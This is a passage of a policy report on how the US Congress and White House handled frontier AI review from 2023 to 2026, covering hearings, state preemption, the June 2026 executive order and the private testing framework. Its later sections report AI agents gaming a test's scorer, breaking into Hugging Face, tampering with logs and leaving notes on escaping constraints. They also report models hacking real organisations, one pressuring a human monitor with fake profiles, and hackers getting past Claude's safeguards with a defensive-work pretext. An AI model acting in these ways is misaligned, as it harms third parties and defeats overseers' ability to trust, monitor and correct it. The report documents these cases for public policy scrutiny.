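So Altman changed his mind less about testing than about the government's power to withhold approval. He was comfortable with voluntary testing in 2026. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called the administration's review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process". He also said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after his first testimony. He thought it had failed to do so because the technology moved quickly and it was difficult to regulate the right things without slowing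 innovation.

Mowshowitz offered a simpler explanation in his post on the May hearing, guessing that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the new mood in Washington. Stratechery's interviewer had raised almost the opposite suspicion about Altman's earlier position, that he wanted regulation to hold back competitors. Altman replied that the rules would have affected only OpenAI, Google and a few others.

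Self-interest can explain both asking for licenses and opposing them, so the fact that each position suited OpenAI at the time doesn't establish a motive. The timing is somewhat better evidence of self-interest. In January 2025 Altman had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, and OpenAI had much to gain from a friendly administration. But the timing is also consistent with Altman having sincerely concluded that a licensing agency would work badly or never pass Congress. Fortune (2025) also noted that the hearing was all about geopolitics, and witnesses who are asked about a race tend to talk about speed.

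### A hearing on China that turned to loss of control

The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" on June 25, 2025. The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI; and Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist. Most of the discussion was about China, including chip smuggling, export controls and energy. Mowshowitz took notes from the video in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. He is very worried about advanced AI, which probably influenced what he chose to quote, but he also criticized much of what the worried members said.

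Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a film clip to illustrate an AI army that had escaped human control. He said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", and that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. His condition for release, like Bengio's 2023 proposal, puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Clark told the committee that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" and that safety also mattered. He expected that someone could build AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for tighter export controls and more federal capacity to test models.

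Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about two pieces of Anthropic's research. In one, its model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. The other concerned "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behavior. Dunn asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because companies publish such findings and testing can reduce the risk. He added that testing for a sleeper agent would probably take a month. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer." His doubt was reasonable, since publishing a finding about dangerous behavior does not by itself remove the behavior.

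Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that could soon do its own research and development. Clark said nobody would want a system capable of blackmail to design its successor. Moran also asked what red line China must not be allowed to cross, and Beall named automated AI research. Beall had earlier described two races, one between countries for power and another toward superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He said everyone could lose the second race. On that view, China is a reason to watch for loss of control, because a rival could also lose control of its system.

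Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, thought that safety and speed were in conflict. Clark compared AI to cars, saying that carmakers had sold more of them by adding seat belts and airbags. Mahnken replied that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down and that China was not having a similar debate. Clark's comparison works best for defects that customers notice. Buyers have much less reason to pay for protection against dangers that mainly affect other people.

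The exchange most relevant to pre-release review came late, when a member pointed out that NIST's tests were voluntary and asked if some minimum outside verification should be mandatory. Clark said it was "too early", because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, which he wanted ready within a year. In 2023 Amodei, the head of Clark's company, had asked Congress to require tests while it funded better ones. The company, like OpenAI, was now asking for less. Clark's own forecast put the systems he was worried about only months after the tests would be ready, which left little time to pass a law once the tests were agreed.

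Peter Wildeford, another commentator, called the hearing Congress's most serious discussion of AGI so far, while Mowshowitz found most of it depressingly focused on China. Both can be right, because a hearing's title shows what the chair wanted to discuss, but each member controls five minutes of questions. The time limit also restricted what members learned. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence with no time left for an answer, and Beall ran out of time as he began to explain what an international agreement on it should include.

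The Commerce hearing had matched its title much more closely. Senator John Fetterman did ask about the singularity, the idea that AI could improve itself at a runaway pace, and Altman recommended "humility and some caution". Smith briefly mentioned biological weapons while discussing chip exports, but nobody followed up on his point or Fetterman's.

### How state laws became part of the race

States had begun to write AI laws while Congress debated. At the Commerce hearing, Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, linked these laws to competition with China. She said America's lead was down to about six months and asked what a "patchwork" of state rules would do to it. Altman said it would be "quite bad" and that he couldn't imagine how to comply with 50 sets of rules. Intrator feared building an expensive data center in a state that later restricted its use. The argument was that differing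 state rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. This is plausible, but none of the witnesses estimated how much delay any existing state law had caused.

Cruz ended by asking if the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for state regulation or another form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Altman didn't know what a learning period meant, but he liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Smith wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", so he, at least, saw preemption and review as compatible.

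The proposal that followed included the preemption but no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee put a provision in that year's budget bill to stop states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, whereas most bills effectively need 60 votes, but Senate rules exclude provisions without a real effect on the budget. The Senate's version therefore made the ban a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money.

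At the select committee's hearing in June, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked Clark about the patchwork of state laws. Clark wanted a federal framework too, but he said that blocking state laws without one would create a regulatory vacuum at the moment powerful AI arrived.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. Even Cruz voted for removal, after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn had just collapsed. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on children and on artists' likenesses. Many senators could support national rules and still object to a ban that didn't include any.

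In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold billions of dollars in broadband funds, according to Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. She thought the order was unconstitutional, although she had welcomed the veto of one state law that she thought went too far. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said the order could not preempt state legislation. In November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose preemption.

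An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the order also directed him and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to work on legislation. Their proposal was supposed to leave in place lawful state rules on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. He did not list frontier safety among these exceptions.

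### The role Kratsios gave CAISI

Kratsios testified to a House Science subcommittee on January 14, 2026, about the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. He described three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, building data centers and energy supplies, and exporting American technology. He said that the American lead had narrowed by 2024 and that the administration was resisting "global AI governance" at the United Nations and elsewhere.

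He also gave a domestic version of the patchwork argument. In the Tech Policy Press transcript, he says that 50 sets of rules would favor large technology companies because startups could not afford to comply. Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for a single federal approach in May, but differing state rules could still hurt startups more than large companies. His argument is weaker against laws aimed at frontier developers, such as California's law of September 2025, which puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

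Kratsios wanted existing agencies to regulate AI according to its use. The Food and Drug Administration would handle AI in medical diagnosis, and the Federal Aviation Administration would handle drones. CAISI would develop methods of measuring models for companies and agencies to apply. He approved of CAISI's change from a safety institute to a center for standards and innovation.

When asked about standard evaluation documents for AI models, he regretted an "overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He expected most businesses to use smaller models adapted to particular jobs, and thought NIST should help them test those. That makes sense for checking whether a bank's or a hospital's model works reliably. But a dangerous new ability is likely to appear first in one of the few frontier models, and the agency that regulates hospitals has no obvious reason to look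 for cyberweapons.

The subcommittee's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, praised CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek and proposed establishing the center in law so that each new administration would not have to start again. Kratsios called CAISI important but did not directly endorse the idea. Democrats asked how NIST could do more work with fewer resources, citing a $325 million budget cut and the loss of more than 400 employees. Kratsios said he wasn't familiar with those dismissals. His testimony describes the administration's position in January 2026. The administration later sought early access to frontier models because models had become able to find software flaws.

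### What drove the change?

The best-supported explanation is the change of chairs. Cruz chose the subject and the witnesses, and his announcement stated the hearing's purpose. He had also held these views for some time. Smith reminded him of a 2024 op-ed he had co-written that used the early internet as its model. Altman's two appearances therefore differed partly because the committees did. A Democrat who feared repeating the mistakes of social media chaired the first, while Cruz, a Republican, feared copying Europe.

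DeepSeek made competition with China more credible. In February, Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a bill with a Republican to keep DeepSeek's product off government devices, and several senators cited the company in May. Intrator said DeepSeek had made a much wider public aware that China was a serious competitor. After its release, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead" than before, according to Fortune (2025). But when Cruz asked him about DeepSeek in May, he called it "not a huge deal", partly because its app no longer seemed likely to overtake ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) attributed the new mood to both DeepSeek and the new administration. Both arrived on the same day, so it is impossible to tell from their timing which mattered more.

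Congress began moving away from licensing before Trump's inauguration and DeepSeek's breakthrough, so neither can explain the shift. In May 2024, while Democrats held the Senate, Schumer's group avoided specifying when tests should be mandatory. The bipartisan House task force declined to recommend licensing in December 2024, a month before both events. Nvidia's chief scientist had argued to senators in 2023 that American restrictions would send the work abroad, and in 2025 that argument moved to the center of the debate.

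Company interests clearly influenced what the witnesses asked for. Su wanted simpler export rules, Intrator wanted faster permits, and Altman admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit" when he stressed the importance of winning with products. It is harder to show that those interests caused the change, because the companies also wanted to sell products in 2023. The new administration gave them more reason to present their requests as a way to beat China. Even AI safety groups adapted. Tech Brew found that they now tended to argue in terms of national security.

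## How did Congress respond to models that can find software flaws?

In January 2026 Kratsios regretted that so much testing effort had gone into a few frontier models. Anthropic later announced a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. By June the administration was asking developers for early access to frontier models. The White House made the policy, while Congress held hearings and sent letters. Members of both parties called such models a national security problem, but some were content for developers to show the government their models voluntarily, while others wanted a law requiring it.

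### Two hearings on one day in December 2025

On December 17, 2025, two House Homeland Security subcommittees jointly questioned Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) lists Royal Hansen of Google, Eddy Zervigon and Michael Coates as the other witnesses. In its request to Anthropic, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited the company's finding, published in November, that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to try to break into about 30 targets, including major technology firms.

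The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was doing defensive work for legitimate companies, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. These findings come from Anthropic's own investigation, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how well criminals can use its product.

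Claude was already being sold to the public and had safeguards, so a reviewer who had checked only whether it refused openly criminal requests would have missed the problem. Graham wanted companies and NIST to test models faster, and wanted to stop sales of the most powerful chips to China. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said, "Forget ideologies, politics and who you voted for, this is about national security."

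An Energy and Commerce subcommittee met the same day to discuss AI and biology. Its chair, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, praised AI's promise for drug discovery but said the government had to keep checking whether its safeguards were adequate. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes some of the exchanges. One witness, Dr. Pannu, said Congress could make gene synthesis screening mandatory, which would require companies that make custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Another, Mr. McKnight, described using AI to analyze DNA in samples from places such as airports and estimate whether someone had engineered an organism.

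Both proposals would apply after a model had provided help. They can work because a pathogen design does no harm until someone makes the pathogen, and the government can control that physical step. A software attack has no such step, and a model acting as an agent can carry out the attack as well as write it. The defense at that stage is to fix the software before it is attacked, and allowing time for those fixes became the main argument for delaying the next generation of models.

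### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which could find previously unknown software flaws and exploit them on its own. Security specialists call these flaws zero-days because the software's maker has had no days to fix them. Anthropic did not release Mythos generally. Ogles later told his subcommittee that the company had judged the model too dangerous for that and had shared it with roughly 50 large companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their systems before an adversary could exploit them.

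A model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can use a single flaw immediately, but a defender has to write a fix, check that it does not break anything and get every customer to install it. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage for a while. Giving defenders the model first is supposed to reverse that.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, said in written testimony in June that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities they had not known about. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met with major banks in April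 to discuss the model, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Ogles said his committee had spent months in roundtables, hearings and briefings with AI and cybersecurity companies.

Attackers did not need Mythos to start finding flaws with AI, however. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, testified that Google had caught criminals who used an AI model to help find a zero-day and turn it into a weapon (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw before the criminals could exploit it widely. It was the only confirmed case Google had seen, but Joyce inferred that governments were doing the same and that other AI-developed zero-days were already in use. She explained that a weaker model can do this work inside a harness, software that gives the model tools and directs it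 through a task. Withholding the best model can therefore, at most, temporarily limit how many flaws attackers find and how quickly.

### How Chinese copying became part of the problem

Congress also held a hearing in April on Chinese companies copying American models. The main method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make a cheaper version of their own model. Meserole worried about large-scale distillation that breaks the original developer's terms of service. The copy can acquire the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, and the copier may then release it as an open-weight model.

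Ogles connected this to biology as well as hacking. He said American laboratories train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons, but this protection disappears when a foreign adversary copies a model and strips out the safeguards. His committee and the House select committee on China had opened a joint investigation into the spread of Chinese models.

Meserole estimated that leading foreign models had once trailed American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trailed by four to six. He did not think it a coincidence that a large trade in distillation had grown over the same period. The timing is consistent with distillation narrowing the gap, but Chinese developers also do their own research, and his estimate does not separate the effects of the two. He added that the forum's members, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had not discussed how to counter distillation because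 they were unsure how much cooperation between competitors antitrust law allows. He wanted clearer guidance.

Distillation makes review before release seem more urgent, because if a copy without safeguards will offer the same dangerous ability within six months, defenders need to know about it as early as possible. It also makes review seem less effective, because an American reviewer would examine only the original model. Detecting the copying and limiting access to the original are more direct remedies, and a witness could support both without wanting any rule about release.

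### The order Trump would not sign in May

In early May, CAISI signed voluntary testing agreements with three more developers. The Congressional Research Service noted in its July analysis of the June order that the earlier agreements gave NIST access to major models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. As CAISI signed the new agreements, the White House was drafting an executive order that would give the national security agencies a larger role.

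The first version was apparently much stricter than the one Trump signed. In an October letter, which Li (2026) summarized for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote that a May draft from the Office of the National Cyber Director would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked a model if it found the risk unacceptable. Citing press reports, the senators said officials made the scheme voluntary and narrowed it after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

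Trump was due to sign an executive order for a voluntary version on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't like certain aspects of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. "We're leading everybody," he said, as quoted in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

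Other conservatives wanted more than the draft offered. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures aligned with Trump's movement had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that the companies were also divided, with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg opposing parts of the draft and OpenAI supporting it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, accepted that a participating company would release its models later than a rival that did not take part, and that officials who chose the early users could favor some companies over others. They thought the danger justified these drawbacks. They argued that without an order, the government would still seek access to models, but privately and on terms it set case by case.

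Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The main change was to the length of the government's early access.

| | Early draft, as Warren and Blumenthal describe it | Draft withdrawn on May 21 | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Time for review | 60 days, then 75 days with limited users | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Power to block a model | Yes | None | None |

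### What the June order does

Much of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) concerns the government's own defenses. It tells agencies to secure their networks, and it gives the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which industry and government can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The part on frontier models gave officials 60 days to build a process with these steps:

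1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
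4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

A final clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. Every step depends on the developer's consent, and the order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. Coverage also depends only on a model's cyber abilities. Being able to help someone make a pathogen would not bring a model under the order, even though Ogles mentioned both dangers when he praised it two days later.

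The licensing clause restricts how officials may use this part of the order. It doesn't prevent Congress from passing a stricter law or limit the government's other powers. On June 12, ten days after the administration ruled out a licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators described the episode in a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Officials later described the reason as a narrow jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They let a set of trusted partners return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

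### Reactions in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed part of the order and complained about the delay. *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) calls it a "course correction" that revived ideas from Biden's 2023 order and from bills his committee had already passed. At a Senate Finance hearing on June 3, he told Bessent that having "only a voluntary regime" would put banks and national security at risk. He said an earlier draft he had seen was stronger.

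Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety. He said the only change from the previous draft was that the clearinghouse had to be ready in 30 days rather than 90. But according to PPC Land, the draft that leaked in May already gave the clearinghouse 30 days. The period that went from 90 days to 30 was the government's early access to models. Warner may have been thinking of the mandatory version.

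Warren wrote to Bessent soon afterward. In the letter, quoted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she said the review was "entirely optional" and companies could ignore it whenever it became inconvenient. She asked for mandatory standards and wanted him to testify.

Some Republicans questioned who was in charge. Michael McCaul of Texas asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin why the Treasury would run the clearinghouse instead of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend networks. Mullin answered that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain, and that the two departments were working together.

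### The House hearing of June 4, 2026

Ogles's subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity two days after Trump signed the order, though it had already planned the hearing. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides the full transcript. Only four members spoke, two from each party, so the hearing is a small sample of opinion in Congress, but it included an unusually direct discussion of whether review should be mandatory.

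Ogles said the president was right to act and that the government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models could do. He asked the subcommittee to imagine Chinese state hackers, already inside American power and water systems, with a model that found flaws faster than any human team. He promised to watch how CISA turned early access into practical help for infrastructure operators, but he did not call for mandatory review. He also worried that cheap Chinese open-weight models would become the standard choice for developers worldwide, and he wanted capable American alternatives.

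Meserole said the new abilities were in line with forecasts from more than a year earlier, not a sudden jump. By his count, this was the third time in three or four years, after ChatGPT and DeepSeek, that something experts had expected surprised policymakers. He proposed that companies and government build closer ties and share more information, and said he was not there to advocate particular policies. His observation could also support legislation, because if researchers can forecast a dangerous ability a year ahead, Congress has some time to write rules before it arrives. The observation also weakens the excuse that technology moves too quickly to regulate, although lawmakers cannot determine from a trend in test scores what the rules should be.

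Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs a software security company, focused more on repairs. He said Anthropic had used Mythos to find and disclose about 1,500 vulnerabilities, of which only 6%, or around 90, had been fixed. Some of the rest were probably reported too recently for anyone to have dealt with them, but even so, fixing flaws now seems to be slower than finding them. A 30-day head start is worth much less if software maintainers cannot use it to fix flaws.

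AI is also producing a lot of new code to defend. Cable said developers had committed 14 times as much code on GitHub, the main site for sharing it, in 2026 as in 2025. His company found vulnerabilities in 13% of the changes AI agents made. He wanted Congress to pay for rewriting important open-source software to remove whole classes of flaws at once. Programmers have known about one of these, the buffer overflow, since 1972, and newer programming languages largely prevent it. He also said giving coding agents the right security instructions reduced vulnerabilities by 60% among his customers. His company sells that kind of help, so the number needs independent support.

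Matthew Guariglia, of the civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worried about what the government would do with early access. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret to use it for spying. He gave the example of EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw that the NSA had discovered and that hostile hackers later used too. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. Guariglia said that nothing in the order ensured the government would report the flaws it found instead of hoarding them. The order makes access subject to "use" requirements but does not specify which uses they would forbid.

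He also warned that companies on good terms with the administration might get the best defensive tools while others went without. This concern is hard to dismiss when the government helps choose the trusted partners and does not have to explain its choices. Officials could use what they learn from early access to protect the public, but also to launch attacks or play favorites. A mandatory scheme would have the same problem unless the law limited what reviewers could do with their findings.

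Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected that the order did not address privacy or surveillance. She wanted Congress to "make companies prove their systems are safe before release at every step". She also asked Congress to replace voluntary pledges with rules that carry real consequences, and to leave state AI laws alone in the meantime. Illinois lawmakers had just sent their governor a bill that would require outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices.

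Magaziner argued more narrowly for a legal duty. He was glad that the order set up some kind of vetting. But he thought the country had been lucky that Anthropic chose to warn the government and let defenders prepare, because another developer might release a similar model to everyone at once or sell it to the highest bidder. He described relying on voluntary cooperation as "crossing our fingers", and suggested that a mandatory process could be as short as the 30 days in the order.

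Cable preferred the voluntary approach. When Magaziner asked what would stop a developer from selling a dangerous model to the highest bidder, Cable answered that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind the frontier, so adversaries already had much of this ability. He thought the best response was to get strong models to many defenders quickly. This is a reason to doubt that delay achieves much, but it doesn't address the sale Magaziner asked about, which nothing in the order would stop. Magaziner returned to the thousands of flaws that banks had found with Mythos, which suggested to him that even a short head start mattered.

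None of them disputed that the danger was real or that it concerned national security. Cable thought speed and wide access would favor defenders. Magaziner and Ramirez both supported a legal duty but disagreed about how strict it should be. Magaziner, who did not trust every future developer to behave as Anthropic had, wanted something close to compulsory early access for the government. Ramirez wanted something closer to licensing, which was much stricter because a company could give the government 30 days with a model and still be unable to prove it safe.

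Magaziner also asked which agency should house a vetting body, whether or not vetting was mandatory. He mentioned the Treasury, Commerce and CISA. Meserole did not choose one, but said the work required testing specialists and that CAISI had developed that expertise.

### The framework that the White House kept private

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." On August 4 officials reviewed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it.

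Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weight models. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who used them.

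Axios also reported that the framework would limit employees' access during that period. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, which few earlier proposals had attempted. But the restriction would come late in development, because companies are supposed to submit a model when it is almost finished.

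Excluding open-weight models leaves a large gap, since the Chinese models that worried Ogles are mostly open-weight. An American review could not have stopped their release, but the government could download and test them afterward. Some American developers of open-weight models also told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked government-approved. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were thinking about including open-weight models.

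The White House had some grounds for secrecy. If it published the benchmark, adversaries could learn which abilities the government feared most, or developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Officials also said the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the program worked.

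Democrats had several complaints. The five senators who wrote about the June suspension, including Warner, argued that unpredictable decisions would hurt the United States in its competition with China, because customers and allies might choose a Chinese model if the government could cut off an American one without notice. They also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's network. They asked which laws the administration was relying on, whether outside experts could take part in testing, and how a company could appeal. They wanted Congress to write a public framework into law. These senators used competition with China to argue for clear legal rules, though Cruz and the company heads had used it in 2025 to argue against government approval.

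Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wanted oversight in a civilian agency where people could see and question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objected, telling Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The industry critics who worried Trump in May had feared the same outcome.

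In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the White House framework for testing AI models. The framework was still private on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Two weeks later Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, pressed the White House for more AI oversight and warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids, according to Gold's *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026).

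Warren and Blumenthal followed with their October letter about the drafts. They requested records of the administration's dealings with technology companies and asked whether it had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups or infrastructure operators. They also asked which abilities the tests measured and what the government would do if a model failed one.

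## What did Congress hear about AI agents acting against instructions?

The June order dealt with the risk that people would use a model to attack computer systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being asked to. Members of both parties demanded an explanation, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30. Bengio had warned senators about loss of control in 2023, but mostly as a future danger. Lawmakers now had a real case to investigate, though OpenAI controlled most of the evidence.

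### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and code. On July 16 it announced that an intruder had entered its systems and that it suspected an AI agent. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own. The company had been running a cybersecurity test with its models' safeguards deliberately lowered.

The fullest figures came from Chris Painter, president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and had investigated the incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter told senators OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents during the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face, which is 7% of all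 the agents but more than half of those on the board. Many of the other 93% may never have come across the board, so the fact that they didn't take part doesn't show that they were well behaved.

METR found that the agents were trying to fool the software that scored the test, Semafor reported. House Democrats had described a narrower aim in August, when it looked as if the agents simply wanted the test answers. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of the effort to fool the software. He said the agents had worked out how to cheat and then spent days trying to conceal it, including by interfering with logs. They seem to have wanted a good score, and the evidence given to Congress does not suggest that they meant to harm Hugging Face. But they recognized that their conduct was out of bounds, and none of them alerted a human.

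METR had limited access. Semafor reported that three outside investigators, including a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They gathered about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Some were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators used AI to help analyze them, and they said they could not rule out errors. The main figures are probably sound, because OpenAI had a strong reason to correct any that were too high. Claims about what the agents intended are less certain.

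### Three letters from House Democrats

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, organized three letters on August 10. In the letter to Altman, 29 House members asked OpenAI to release the logs and answer 23 questions by August 24 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

Some of the members' questions were about the break-in, such as whether OpenAI had noticed it before Hugging Face did. The members also asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. They asked which company systems would let a model influence the training or testing of a later one. Reuters had reported that an agent left notes on how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and the members asked for a description of every such case.

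The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released a similar letter to Amodei, signed by 22 of the same members. On July 30 Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models had hacked three real organizations during tests, with the first hack in April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company.

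Anthropic argued that these were operational failures rather than alignment failures, because the models believed the internet they had reached was simulated. If that is right, the main remedy is a better test environment, but if the models suspected their targets were real, the problem lies in the models too. The members pointed out that Anthropic's evidence seemed to be the reasoning the models wrote down, and that Anthropic itself had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behavior. They asked whether the company had checked in any other way, for example by rerunning the tests under different conditions.

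A separate incident gives some support to their doubts. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5, one of the three models, tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during a test and created fake profiles to pressure a person monitoring it. In October the institute said it had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks. The result makes a mistaken belief less convincing as a complete explanation for Anthropic's three cases, though it does not show what the models believed in them.

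In the third letter, 19 members (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, for immediate open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They also raised the threat to jobs and said Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the dangers of AI.

As members of the minority, they could only ask. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that the decision belonged to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting very productive and spoken of a "light touch" framework. Nothing published on the day of the letters suggested he had changed his mind.

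Both companies replied, but Casar found neither reply transparent enough. OpenAI's August 31 reply referred him to METR's investigation, a conference presentation and several technical reports. Casar (2026) called this insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs, said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or named any law enforcement or government agency it had told about the incident. OpenAI had good reason to withhold some of the logs, which presumably contain working methods of attack, but that reason does not apply to a count of earlier incidents.

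### Two senators investigate

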